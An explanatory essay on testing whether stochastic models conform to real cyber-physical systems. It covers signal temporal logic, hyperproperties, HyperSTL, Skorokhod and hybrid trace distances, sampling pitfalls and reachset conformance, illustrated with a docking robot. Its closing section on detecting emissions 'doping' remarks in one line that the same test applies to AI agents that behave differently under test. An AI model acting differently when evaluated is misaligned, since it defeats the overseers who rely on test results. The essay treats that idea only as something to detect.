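# Testing whether a stochastic model matches a real system, with conformance written as a hyperproperty

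## Models, real systems and properties that compare traces

Conformance is a relation between two systems whose behaviours are close enough that a result about one gives information about the other. Usually one is a model, such as a simulator or a set of equations, and the other is the real system it represents, such as a car engine or a power grid. Conformance testing means running both and comparing the records. Researchers were testing digital circuits against finite-state models in the 1960s, as Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020) recount in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*. Much later, researchers extended conformance testing to cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery. Khakpour and Mousavi, in *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, still found several rival definitions in use.

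### Why engineers analyse a model

During design, some or all of a system's components do not exist yet, so engineers can only run models of them and their surroundings (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Even when the machine exists, simulated runs are cheaper than real ones and do not damage equipment. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the usual loop, in which the designer models the physical parts and the operating environment, writes control software against that model, tests the combination, changes something and tests again. After every change, the designer has to repeat the analysis for each requirement.

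Suppose a small robot must drive itself to within 5 cm of a charging dock in 10 seconds. An engineer runs a simulator of the robot 1,000 times, and the simulated robot succeeds in 990 runs. This result is evidence about the real robot only if the simulator and the robot behave alike in the respects that matter for docking, under the conditions in which the robot will drive.

Maler, in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, lists the premises of formal verification, the attempt to prove that all behaviours of a system meet a requirement. The engineer needs a very faithful model, requirements that correctly separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for the computation to finish. Software comes close to having a faithful model, because a chain of exact descriptions connects a program to gates and transistors. Physical machines have no such chain, and their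 models are at best useful approximations. Whether a model of a robot is faithful is therefore an empirical question, and a definition of conformance is an attempt to state that question precisely enough to test.

*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) defines two systems as conforming when they satisfy the same set of requirements, so that the analysis of one transfers to the other or one can safely replace the other. (Some engineers also use the word for agreement between a system and its design specification, which is a different relation.) The paper also compares the full and simplified versions of a widely used model of a Toyota powertrain and finds that they do not conform in startup time, the time that the air-to-fuel ratio takes to reach its working region. This suggests that a model's wide use is weak evidence of its fidelity. The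 result applies only to startup time. Two systems can agree in one quantity and differ in another, so a statement that a model "conforms" is incomplete unless it names the quantity compared.

### Traces and systems that behave randomly

A trace records the values of the observed variables over time during one execution. For the docking robot, the observed variable is d, the distance to the dock in centimetres. If d is sampled once a second from second 0 to second 10, a trace might be 200, 160, 120, 85, 55, 32, 16, 8, 4, 3, 3. The model is tested only against the variables the engineer records, so if a robot scraped the wall on its way in but produced the same trace, the test would not detect the scrape.

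A black-box system is one that an observer can run and record but not look into. The real robot is effectively a black box, since nobody has its exact equations, and a large simulator may be one too. Maler notes that checking a trace against a requirement takes no mathematical model of the system, and that the trace can come from either a simulator or a real machine. The same program can therefore check traces from both, but it covers only the runs that someone has recorded.

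If the robot receives the same commands twice, the two traces will differ a little. Sensors have measurement noise, and actuators vary from one copy to the next. A system is stochastic if the same input can yield different traces. A comparison of two such systems must account for the different traces each can produce, some of which are more likely than others.

In *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019) proposed a general model of cyber-physical systems called the probabilistic uncertain system. It has an initial state, an input I(t) that varies over time, and a list of parameters D(t) that follows some probability distribution. The parameters are the only source of randomness, so the system produces exactly one trace once the initial state, the input and the parameter values are fixed.

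The 2021 paper by the same group uses a bouncing ball as a simple example. The ball's state is its height and velocity, it takes no input, and its one parameter, gravitational acceleration, is drawn from a normal distribution. A single draw determines every later bounce. For the docking robot, I(t) would be the sequence of motor commands, and D(t) might contain the wheel friction, battery charge and distance-sensor error at each moment.

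The definition assumes almost nothing about a system's internal workings, so it can cover both a simulator and a machine. It also allows for uncertainty in measured constants. In the Toyota model, a polynomial with five coefficients determines the flow of intake air. Engineers fitted these coefficients to data from experiments that had errors, so Wang and colleagues treat the coefficients as random variables rather than known numbers.

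The modeller chooses whether to treat a quantity as an input or a parameter, as the 2019 paper says. The slope of the warehouse floor could be either. If it is an input, a result holds only for the slope tested, whereas if it is a parameter, the result covers a distribution of slopes. That distribution should match the slopes the robot will actually meet.

### Requirements on one trace

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for timed requirements on a single real-valued trace. Maler and his collaborators introduced it, at first with analog and mixed-signal circuits in mind. Its simplest formulas compare a quantity with a threshold at one moment, as in d ≤ 5. Temporal operators then fix when the comparison has to hold. "Eventually", written ◇[a,b], requires it at some moment between a and b seconds from now. "Always", written □[a,b], requires it at every moment in that interval. The docking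 requirement becomes

φ = ◇[0,10] (d ≤ 5)

The operators can be nested. For example, ◇[0,10] □[0,3] (d ≤ 5) requires the robot to come within 5 cm at some moment in the first ten seconds and stay that close for the next three seconds, which rules out a robot that reaches the dock and bounces off. "Always" can also be defined using "eventually", because a condition always holds when its negation does not eventually hold.

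A plain yes or no loses a good deal. A trace that gets to 4.9 cm and a trace that gets to 1 cm both satisfy φ, yet an engineer would trust them differently. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed a graded value for a related logic, and the STL version follows a few rules that Bartocci and colleagues set out. The robustness of a trace is the margin by which it satisfies or violates a requirement. For the comparison d ≤ 5 at one moment, the margin is 5 − d. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its interval, "always" takes the smallest, and negation flips the sign. For docking this gives

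ρ = max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 10 of (5 − d(t)) = 5 − (the smallest distance reached)

The trace above gets to 3 cm, so its robustness is 2 cm. A trace that stalled at 9 cm would have robustness −4 cm.

A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative value means that it does not, while a value of zero does not settle which. If a trace satisfies the formula with margin ρ, so does every other trace that stays less than ρ away from it at each moment. In the docking case, for example, the simulated robot is 3 cm from the dock at second 9. If the real robot's distance differs from the simulated one by less than 2 cm at every moment, then the real robot is less than 5 cm away at second 9 and has docked in time.

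That argument already contains most of the method in its simplest form. It combines a margin in the model with closeness between the traces to reach a conclusion about the real machine. But the argument is conservative. Suppose the real robot followed the simulated course exactly but one second late. The two traces would differ by as much as 40 cm in the early seconds, far beyond the margin, but the robot would still be 4 cm from the dock at second 9. Whether the argument applies therefore depends heavily on how one measures the distance between traces.

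### Why a match takes more than one trace

The docking requirement is what Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a trace property in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system whose set of traces is T satisfies it when every trace in T belongs to P. Each trace can therefore be checked separately, and a single trace outside P is enough to show that the system violates the property.

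A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it when the system's set of traces T is a member. Clarkson and Schneider use response times as an example. "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. They coined the term in 2008, but according to Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, many fields had studied such properties long before. Much of the early work came from computer security, where checking that secret commands do not affect what an outsider sees requires comparing a run that contains the commands with a run that does not.

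"The model matches the robot" is also a hyperproperty. Suppose the real robot produces the trace given earlier and docks at second 8. We can't tell from that trace alone whether the simulator is accurate. The simulator looks accurate if its runs dock between seconds 7 and 9. If they all dock at second 4, it is wrong about this robot, even though every real and simulated trace meets the docking requirement.

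If a trace property holds for a set of traces, it also holds for every subset, since removing traces cannot introduce a bad one. Matching can fail when traces are removed, so it is not a trace property. Suppose a match requires each trace of the robot to have a close counterpart among the traces of the model. Removing the model's slow runs leaves the robot's slow runs without counterparts, though no remaining trace has changed. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A stricter version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing that the original could not do, but it leaks the secret every time.

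Conformance reduces to a property of single traces when the model is deterministic. The model then yields one known curve for a given input, and "the robot stays within 3 cm of this curve" is an ordinary trace property of the robot. In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues consider the related question of how sensitive a system is to errors in its parameters. They acknowledge that a hyperproperty would be unnecessary if reference values were known in advance, but add that such values are usually unavailable for complex systems. A stochastic model has no single curve to serve as the reference.

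A hyperproperty is defined for a single system, but conformance relates two. Clarkson and Schneider suggest in passing that one can form the product of two systems, which is a single system whose traces are sequences of paired states. Here, each pair consists of the simulated distance and the real distance at one moment. A condition on both systems then becomes a hyperproperty of the product.

A comparison can also be between two runs of the same machine under different conditions. In the best-known failure of conformance, Volkswagen's emission control software behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road. Biewer and colleagues look for such tampering by driving a car through the official test cycle and then through a slight variation of it. A large increase in emissions after a small change in driving suggests that someone tailored the car to the test, which results from the official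 cycle alone would not reveal.

STL cannot express any of this, because each of its formulas refers to only one trace. *Hyperproperties of real-valued signals* (Nguyen, Kapinski and colleagues, 2017) presents HyperSTL, which lets a formula begin with "for every trace" or "there is a trace" and then compare values from several traces at the same moment. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses HyperSTL to plan the path of a robot that must hide its destination from an onlooker, a condition that depends on where else the robot could still be going. For docking, conformance in HyperSTL would require that for every trace of the robot there is a trace of the model such that the two distances differ by at most 3 cm throughout the ten seconds.

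It is easier to write such a requirement than to show that a system meets it. HyperSTL grew out of quality assurance, with a focus on testing, and *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) reports that a program to check it exhaustively is very difficult to build, especially for models in proprietary tools such as Simulink. A real robot can't be checked exhaustively, because nobody can list all its traces. "For every trace" is also too strict for random behaviour, because one violating run in a million makes the requirement false. HyperPSTL, a probabilistic relative of HyperSTL, replaces "every" and "there is" with probabilities.

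The same problem arises with world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions and are often learned from data. Could a conformance test certify that a world model is a faithful substitute for the environment where an AI agent is deployed?

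## Measuring how far one trace is from another

If a robot runs slightly late, whether its trace matches the simulated one depends on how the comparison treats lateness. Biewer and colleagues give three definitions, which differ in how freely an engineer may pair moments of one trace with moments of the other.

### Pointwise, hybrid and Skorokhod conformance

Let x and y be two traces that cover the same ten seconds, and write |x(t) − y(s)| for the distance between the value of x at time t and the value of y at time s.

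Pointwise conformance allows no shift in time. The traces conform within ε if, for every moment t,

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ ε

Hybrid conformance adds a time tolerance τ. Every point on either trace needs a partner on the other trace, within τ in time and within ε in value:

for every t there is an s with |s − t| ≤ τ and |x(t) − y(s)| ≤ ε, and
for every s there is a t with |s − t| ≤ τ and |x(t) − y(s)| ≤ ε

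Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) call this relation (τ, ε)-closeness in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They allow some difference in both timing and value because clock drift and cheap components make a real implementation's output differ from the model's in both.

Skorokhod conformance also requires the partners to keep their order. It relies on a retiming r, a continuous and strictly increasing function that pairs every moment of x with exactly one moment of y. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, compare it to a timeline that one can stretch and compress but not break. The traces conform if some retiming satisfies, for every t,

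|r(t) − t| ≤ τ and |x(t) − y(r(t))| ≤ ε

For the same τ and ε, pointwise conformance implies Skorokhod conformance, and Skorokhod conformance implies hybrid conformance. If x and y conform pointwise, the retiming r(t) = t gives zero shift, and the condition on values is the pointwise one. If x and y are Skorokhod conformant under a retiming r, then each moment t of x has the partner r(t). Each moment s of y also has a partner, the t for which r(t) = s, because r leaves out no moment of y. So both lines of the hybrid definition hold.

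Neither implication works in reverse. For the first, suppose the simulated robot starts 5 m from the dock, drives straight at it at 1 m/s and stops there. The real robot does the same but sets off 0.2 s late. While both are moving, the real robot is 0.2 m farther from the dock, so the traces fail pointwise conformance for any ε below 0.2 m. But if we pair each moment of the simulated run with the moment 0.2 s later in the real run, the two robots are in the same place. A retiming must also pair the two starts, so it has to fit the real robot's wait into a short part of the simulated run, say the first hundredth of a second, during which the simulated robot moves 1 cm. Once both robots have stopped, the retiming can return to pairing equal times without moving the paired positions apart. The traces are therefore Skorokhod conformant with τ = 0.2 s and ε = 1 cm.

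The pointwise measure is even worse for a quantity that jumps. If one trace steps from 0 to 1 and the other makes the same step a millisecond later, their pointwise distance is 1, and shortening the delay does not reduce it. The Skorokhod distance shrinks to zero with the delay, as *Random perturbations of systems with periodic impulse effects* (2026) notes for a close variant of the metric. Small, uneven delays are common. Deshmukh and colleagues mention simulators that use different numerical methods as a source of them, and Biewer and colleagues used human drivers, who can't follow the timing of a prescribed test cycle exactly.

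### When events swap places

Hybrid conformance ignores the order of events. Suppose the engineer records how far the robot is to the right of its centre line. In the simulation the value rises to 10 cm around second 4 and falls to −10 cm around second 5, because the robot swerves right past a box on its left and then left past a box on its right. The real robot makes the same two swerves in the opposite order and hits both boxes.

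With τ = 1 s, these traces are hybrid conformant even for ε = 0. Each point of the simulated right swerve has an identical point in the real right swerve one second later, each point of the simulated left swerve has one in the real left swerve one second earlier, and at all other times both robots are on the centre line. But the traces are not Skorokhod conformant for any ε below 10 cm. A retiming would have to match the peak of the simulated right swerve with a moment around second 5, when the real robot is right of centre, and the peak of the simulated left swerve, which comes later, with a moment around second 4. This is impossible because a retiming must be an increasing function, which preserves order. Biewer and colleagues make the same point with two emission traces in which a rise and a fall change places.

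A larger τ makes this worse. If τ is as long as the whole run, hybrid conformance only requires that both traces visit about the same values at some time. Skorokhod conformance seems the better default for a robot, because the order of events usually matters to the robot's task and because Skorokhod conformance preserves more requirements from one trace to the other. Some implementations reorder events harmlessly, though, and Deshmukh and colleagues accept that those require the weaker relation, hybrid conformance.

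### A single distance, and its units

Deshmukh and colleagues combine the two tolerances into one number. The Skorokhod distance between x and y is the lowest value, over all retimings r, of

max( largest |r(t) − t| , largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| )

This compares seconds with metres, so the result depends on the units. In metres and seconds, the delayed robot is at distance 0.1 from the simulated one, because the best retiming shifts by 0.1 s and leaves a gap of 0.1 m. In centimetres and seconds, the distance is about 0.2, because the best retiming now shifts by about 0.2 s to remove almost the whole gap. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (2018), a survey of such relations, lists this dependence on scale as a feature of the Skorokhod relation.

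The remedy is to rescale first, so that one unit of delay is as bad as one unit of error in value. Choosing the scale is an engineering judgement. For an aircraft pitch controller, Deshmukh and colleagues counted a delay of 0.5 s as equal to an error of 0.08 radians, and set the largest tolerable distance at 1. They then compared the ideal controller with digital versions that read the sensors at intervals. The distance was 0.012 with readings every 0.01 s, 0.39 with readings every 0.3 s and 1.51 with readings every 0.5 s, so only the slowest version exceeded the limit.

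Hybrid conformance is easy to check on recorded data, since a program only has to search a short window around each sample for a match. But the Skorokhod distance requires searching over all retimings. In *Computing the Skorokhod Distance between Polygonal Traces*, Majumdar and Prabhu (2014) gave the first algorithm that computes it exactly for traces whose samples are joined by straight lines. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the traces.

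### Searching for the worst input

Abbas and colleagues define conformance as a measure of distance between two systems, rather than between two traces. They start the model and the implementation from the same conditions, feed both the same input and compare the outputs. The systems are (τ, ε)-close if their outputs are (τ, ε)-close for every starting condition and every input.

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking an implementation against the requirements the model met is not enough, because many requirements exist only in plain-language test plans and nobody specifies most of what a complex machine does. An implementation could satisfy every written requirement and still do something unwanted that the model never did.

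Their definition needs deterministic systems, as Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha (2014) point out in *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. If one input could produce several traces, there would be no single pair to compare. For a model that allows several traces, one can instead check whether they include every trace of the real system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) takes this approach and ranks three such relations by strictness.

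"Every input" covers infinitely many signals, so Abbas and colleagues search for the worst one:

1. They describe the input by a finite list of numbers, such as the throttle position at a few chosen moments.
2. An optimiser picks values, and a program simulates both systems on the resulting input.
3. The program computes the robustness of closeness, which is negative if the outputs are out of tolerance. (To do this, Abbas and colleagues write closeness as a temporal-logic formula.)
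4. The optimiser picks new values to push the robustness down, and stops as soon as it turns negative.

A method that accepts only better candidates can get stuck at an input where the outputs are still close. The search therefore uses global methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape. A bisection on ε, with τ fixed, then estimates the distance. Each step repeats the search, raises ε if it finds a violation or lowers ε if it finds none, and halves the remaining interval.

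In their industrial example, the model was a slightly modified Simulink demonstration of an automatic transmission, with 69 blocks. The "implementation" was a much more detailed commercial engine model from SimuQuest, rather than a physical machine. It had 56 states, many black-box components and a separate treatment of combustion in each cylinder. Both took the throttle angle as input and gave engine speed and vehicle speed as output over 104 seconds. With τ set to 0.0005 s, 31 rounds of halving the search interval put the smallest ε between 4.8833 and 4.8834.

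The method is too uncertain to justify four decimals. The search found a throttle signal on which the two systems were more than 4.8833 apart, which anyone can confirm by replaying the signal, but it only failed to find one that put them more than 4.8834 apart, so a better search might move the whole interval upwards. The value 4.88 is also hard for an engineer to interpret, because the two outputs are in revolutions per minute and miles per hour. And a τ of half a millisecond makes the comparison almost pointwise, so a slightly late gear change counts as an error in speed.

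A counterexample can reveal a failure where few engineers would have thought to look. Deshmukh and colleagues ran a similar search on two engine models that differed only in the controller's numerical integration method. They set a limit of 1.0 on the Skorokhod distance, and after 296 simulations they found an input that produced a distance of 1.04.

Finding no violation is much weaker evidence than finding one, as another experiment by Abbas and colleagues shows. They altered a standard navigation benchmark in 15 ways and looked for runs in which the original and the altered version stayed in different operating modes for more than half a second. They repeated each search 20 times, with 500 simulations per attempt. For one altered version, 13 attempts found such a run and seven did not. An engineer who had made only one of those seven attempts would have seen 500 simulations without a violation,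 even though the two systems do not conform. Simulated annealing guarantees only that the probability of success approaches 1 as the search goes on, and only for inputs that the finite list of numbers can describe.

Proving that no counterexample exists requires an assumption about the system under test. If testers know an upper limit on the number of states in a finite-state implementation, they can build a complete set of tests, meaning that every non-conforming implementation within that limit fails at least one of them. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) extends this idea to conformance within a threshold. A physical robot has a continuum of states, so testers cannot set such a limit for it.

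### How sampling can produce a wrong verdict

The definitions refer to every moment, but instruments record only some. Suppose both traces are sampled once a second in the example of the robot that sets off 0.2 s late. With τ = 0.2 s, each sample can be matched only with the other trace's sample taken at the same time, when the robots are 0.2 m apart. A test with ε = 1 cm therefore fails the late robot, even though it conforms.

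Faster sampling helps here but does not remove the problem in general. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, in *Sound Test-Suites for Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that for practically any model whose output has isolated peaks or troughs, some conforming implementation can fail the test however short the sampling period is. Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example with a thermostat. They made an implementation by lowering the model's temperature curve by 3 degrees and shifting it 0.1 s earlier, so it conforms by construction for τ = 0.1 s and ε = 3 degrees. The model peaks at 18.049 degrees at 2.04 s, and the implementation at 15.049 degrees at 1.94 s. Only the tip of the lower peak is within 3 degrees of the higher one. Sampling every 0.03 s captures the model's peak at 2.04 s but misses the implementation's, which falls between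 the samples at 1.92 s and 1.95 s. By 1.95 s the implementation has cooled to 14.448 degrees, which is 3.601 degrees below the model's peak, so the test fails.

Mohaqeqi and Mousavi fix this by widening ε by the most that the model's output can change within one sampling period. They prove that a conforming implementation then never fails. For the thermostat, Araujo and colleagues calculated an addition of 0.984 degrees, which raises the tolerance to 3.984, and the implementation passes. However, some implementations that are more than 3 degrees off also pass. Sampling more often reduces this problem because it makes the addition smaller. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, the addition is 1 metre at one sample a second and 1 cm at a hundred samples a second.

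Sampling can also hide a real failure, since the output may spike between two samples. Deshmukh and colleagues allow for this by doubling the largest error that sampling can introduce into a single trace and adding the result to the measured distance. This works only if that largest error is known for both traces. An engineer can work it out for the model from its equations, but for the real system it requires knowing a limit on how fast the output can change. As Mohaqeqi and Mousavi acknowledge, a tester who needs that information is no longer treating the system as a black box.

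## Writing conformance as a formula over pairs of traces

A distance measures how far apart two traces are. A definition of conformance must also specify which pairs of traces have to be close. In a temporal logic, the quantifiers specify these pairs. The choice of quantifiers also determines whether an experiment could ever show that a model fails to conform.

### Two systems in one set of traces

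To get the single set of traces that a hyperproperty needs, an engineer can pool the traces of both systems and label each one with its origin. Let M be the model's set of traces and R the real system's. Every trace gets an extra variable o, which stays at 0 throughout a model trace and at 1 throughout a real one. The pooled set is

T = {(x, 0) : x ∈ M} ∪ {(x, 1) : x ∈ R}

Without the label, a formula could not select only mixed pairs and would also compare simulated runs with each other. Biewer and colleagues also extend traces, but they add a clock variable, whose value at time t is t, so that their formulas can refer to the time. They also store a run's input and output in the same trace. Conformance needs this too, because a difference in output is little evidence of a mismatch if the two systems received different inputs.

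For the docking robot, let u be the motor command and d the distance to the dock in centimetres, and write u₁ and d₁ for their values on trace π₁. Conformance within 3 cm is then

∀π₁ ∀π₂ [ (o₁ = 0 ∧ o₂ = 1 ∧ □(u₁ = u₂)) → □(|d₁ − d₂| ≤ 3) ]

where □ without an interval covers the whole run. For every model trace π₁ and every real trace π₂, if the commands agree throughout, then the distances differ by at most 3 cm throughout.

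The formula is also true if no simulated run has the same commands as any real run, because then there is nothing to compare. An engineer can prevent this by recording the robot's commands and replaying them in the simulator.

### "For all, for all" and "for all, there exists"

With two universal quantifiers, every real trace must be close to every model trace with the same input. This suits deterministic systems, which have only one trace per input, but it is too strict for noisy ones. Suppose that at second 7 the robot is 4 cm from the dock in some runs and 20 cm away in others, although the commands are the same. A perfect simulator has the same spread, so it fails because some simulated run differs from some real run by 16 cm at that second.

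More generally, if two model traces are both within ε of the same real trace, they are within 2ε of each other. So if a model has two traces for the same input that are more than 2ε apart, no real system that can receive that input conforms to the model.

The usual alternative changes one quantifier:

∀π₂ ∃π₁ [ o₂ = 1 → (o₁ = 0 ∧ □(u₁ = u₂) ∧ □(|d₁ − d₂| ≤ 3)) ]

For every real trace, some model trace with the same commands must now stay within 3 cm of it. A perfect simulator passes because it can produce every real trace. With a tolerance of zero, this is the relation that *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* calls trace conformance.

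Under this formula the model may also have traces that the robot never produces. These are acceptable in a safety proof because they only make the model more conservative. But a simulator that allowed every possible trace would conform to any robot, and an engineer could prove almost nothing with it. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* describes this as a trade-off between how robustly a model conforms and how useful it is. For nondeterministic systems, Biewer and colleagues require a match in both directions, which also rules out behaviour that only the model has. Even then, the match ignores how often each behaviour occurs. A crash that happens in half of the simulated runs can match one that happens in a millionth of the real runs, which is a reason to replace the quantifiers with probabilities.

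### What a finite number of runs can refute

A single pair of traces that violates the condition refutes a "for all, for all" formula. If a simulated run and a real run had the same commands and drifted 5 cm apart, the formula is false, and no further run can make it true.

If both systems are black boxes, no finite set of observations can refute or confirm a "for all, there exists" formula. When a real run has no counterpart among 1,000 simulated runs, the next simulated run may still match it. And even if every real run so far has a counterpart, the next real run may have none.

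*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) proves a general result of this kind for HyperLTL, a relative of HyperSTL for discrete time steps. Nobody can monitor a formula of the form "for every π there is a π′ such that F always holds" if the values of one trace alone can never violate F and every further observation remains possible. Closeness meets the first condition because, for any distance the robot records, some simulated distance would be close to it.

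An engineer who can analyse the model can refute conformance with one real trace by showing that the model has no corresponding trace. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* presents a way to check this for models that consist of equations plus bounded disturbances, such as errors in torque or sensor noise. Given a measured trace, the method uses linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, to find disturbances within the bounds that make the model reproduce the trace. If there are none and the model is linear, the model cannot produce the trace. For a nonlinear model, the method linearises the equations and adds enough uncertainty to cover the resulting error, so finding suitable disturbances still proves a match, but failing to find them is inconclusive.

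In that paper the program also chooses the bounds. If a model misses some recorded traces, the program widens the uncertainty just enough to match them all, keeping the model's range of outputs as small as it can, instead of rejecting the model. The fitted model matches the recorded traces by construction, so only new traces can test it.

### Comparing reachable sets

A weaker relation compares the two systems one moment at a time. A system's reachable set at time k contains every output it could produce at that time from a given starting state and input. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's at every time in every test case. According to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026), Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea in 2012 and Roehm and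 colleagues formalised it in 2016.

Here different model traces may account for different moments of the same real trace. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* gives the example of a simulated pendulum that hangs at rest. One disturbance moves it by an angle a to one side or the other in the first time step, and it keeps that angle in the second. Its possible traces are therefore (a, a) and (−a, −a), and its reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps. A real pendulum measured at a and then −a would stay inside the reachable sets, although the model cannot produce that sequence. In the linear program, trace conformance requires one set of disturbances that explains the whole run, whereas reachset conformance allows a different set for each time step.

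A formula for reachset conformance would need to put "there is a model trace" after "at every moment". HyperSTL does not allow this, because all its quantifiers come before the temporal operators. If the traces are sampled, the formula can instead begin with one existential quantifier per sample and use a different model trace for each. The docking trace has eleven samples, so its formula would begin with eleven of them.

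Although weak, the relation is enough for requirements that an output never enter a forbidden region. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls it necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the real system. The relation is not enough for requirements about sequences, such as "a robot that has reached the dock stays there".

Lützow and colleagues also prove that connecting reachset-conformant models of a system's parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a reachset-conformant model of the whole. A machine with five parts, each available in three variants, has 243 possible configurations, but an engineer would need to analyse only 15 part models. The definition cannot be checked directly on a real machine because nobody can observe its reachable set. Practical methods instead check that the measured outputs lie in the model's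 reachable sets.

### Comparing values at different moments

The quantified formulas above are in HyperSTL, the logic of Nguyen and colleagues. As Zhao and colleagues set out its grammar, it adds one layer to STL:

Φ ::= ∃π.Φ | ∀π.Φ | φ

A formula Φ is either a quantifier followed by another formula, or an STL formula φ whose comparisons may involve several traces. Each comparison uses the values of all its traces at the same moment.

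This is enough for pointwise conformance, but hybrid conformance compares values up to τ apart in time. According to Biewer and colleagues, HyperSTL cannot express their definitions in a form that allows an efficient search for violations. They therefore added a freeze operator from STL∗, a single-trace logic, and named the result HyperSTL∗. The operator ∗₁ stores the current time in a register, so later comparisons can use a variable's value at that time. For the distance on trace π₁, we can write this value as d₁∗.

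Their formula for hybrid conformance also needs an operator that looks backwards. Let ◆[0,τ] mean "at some moment in the last τ seconds", just as ◇[0,τ] means "at some moment in the next τ seconds". For the docking robot the formula is

□ ∗₁ [ ◇[0,τ] (|d₂ − d₁∗| ≤ ε) ∨ ◆[0,τ] (|d₂ − d₁∗| ≤ ε) ]
∧
□ ∗₂ [ ◇[0,τ] (|d₁ − d₂∗| ≤ ε) ∨ ◆[0,τ] (|d₁ − d₂∗| ≤ ε) ]

Take again the simulated robot that starts 5 m from the dock and drives at 1 m/s, and the real robot that sets off 0.2 s late, with τ = 0.2 s:

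- □ ∗₁ goes through every moment of the simulated run and freezes the distance there. At second 3 this is 2 m.
- ◇[0,τ] looks for that distance in the next 0.2 s of the real run. The real robot is 2 m away at second 3.2, so the condition holds.
- ◆[0,τ] looks for it in the previous 0.2 s, which would help if the real robot were early.
- □ ∗₂ goes through every moment of the real run. At second 3 the real robot is 2.2 m away. The simulated robot was there at second 2.8, so this time the backward search finds the match.

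Neither the formula nor the definition it expresses takes the order of events into account. Biewer and colleagues give formulas for pointwise and hybrid conformance but none for Skorokhod conformance.

The freeze operator also solves a problem with sampled data. Suppose one instrument records at seconds 0, 2 and 4 and another at seconds 0, 1 and 3. The formula "from second 1 to second 4, the two values are always equal" is true of any such pair of traces, however different they are, because the two traces never have values at the same moment in that interval. In HyperSTL∗ a comparison with a missing value is undefined, and "always" skips undefined comparisons. To express pointwise conformance, Biewer and colleagues therefore freeze each recorded value and require a close value on the other trace at the same moment. If there is none, the formula is false.

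Their proofs that the formulas agree with the definitions assume deterministic systems. The assumption seems harmless for two given traces, since the proof for that case doesn't use it. It matters when the formula begins with "for all, for all", because Biewer and colleagues define the property for nondeterministic systems as a match in both directions, which has a different quantifier pattern.

### Checking the formula on recorded traces

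Biewer and colleagues describe a procedure that checks a formula after the runs are over:

1. The program joins the samples of each trace by straight lines and cuts all traces to the length of the shortest.
2. It picks one trace for each quantified variable and treats the chosen traces as a single trace with more variables.
3. Starting from the simplest comparisons, it computes all combinations of current time and stored times at which each part of the formula holds. Because the traces consist of straight lines and the comparisons are linear, these combinations form polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons.
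4. It repeats this for other choices of traces. If a formula with only universal quantifiers is false, it returns a choice that violates it.

With n traces and k quantifiers, there are nᵏ ways to assign traces to the quantifiers. If an engineer pools 1,000 simulated and 50 real runs, two quantifiers give 1,102,500 ordered pairs, but the origin label leaves only 50,000 that need a full evaluation. Each register adds a dimension to the polytopes. The formula for hybrid conformance uses two registers, and the longer formula that Biewer and colleagues build from it to detect manipulation uses seven.

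This procedure can evaluate any quantifier pattern, including "for all, there exists", on a fixed set of recordings. But the verdict applies only to those recordings. If a real run has no counterpart among them, the simulator might still be able to produce one.

For their measurements, Biewer and colleagues used a shortcut that calculates the smallest ε for a given τ. For each sample on one trace, their program finds the smallest gap to any sample within τ of it on the other trace. It keeps the largest of these gaps, repeats the calculation with the traces exchanged, and takes the larger result. For two runs of 1,180 seconds with one sample a second and τ = 2 s, this takes about 12,000 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer.

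### Detecting a manipulated car

Biewer and colleagues developed the logic to detect doping, their term for an intentional change in a system's behaviour against the interests of its users or of society. A device that refuses another manufacturer's charger is one example. A system without doping is clean. Their comparison of two slightly different drives of one car is a test for this. (The same idea applies to AI agents that behave differently under test.) In outline the formula is

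∀π₁ ∀π₂ □ [ inputs close so far → outputs close so far ]

It has the same form as the conformance formula at the beginning of this section, except that both traces come from one system and the inputs only have to be close. A comparison between a simulator and a machine would also have to allow close inputs whenever the two cannot receive identical ones.

A wider tolerance on outputs makes the test more lenient, but a wider tolerance on inputs makes it stricter, because more pairs of runs then have inputs close enough for their outputs to be compared. An older definition, robust cleanness, compares inputs moment by moment. If a driver brakes two seconds late, the speeds briefly differ a great deal, so the inputs no longer count as close and the car passes regardless of its emissions. Biewer and colleagues therefore also allow differences in timing.

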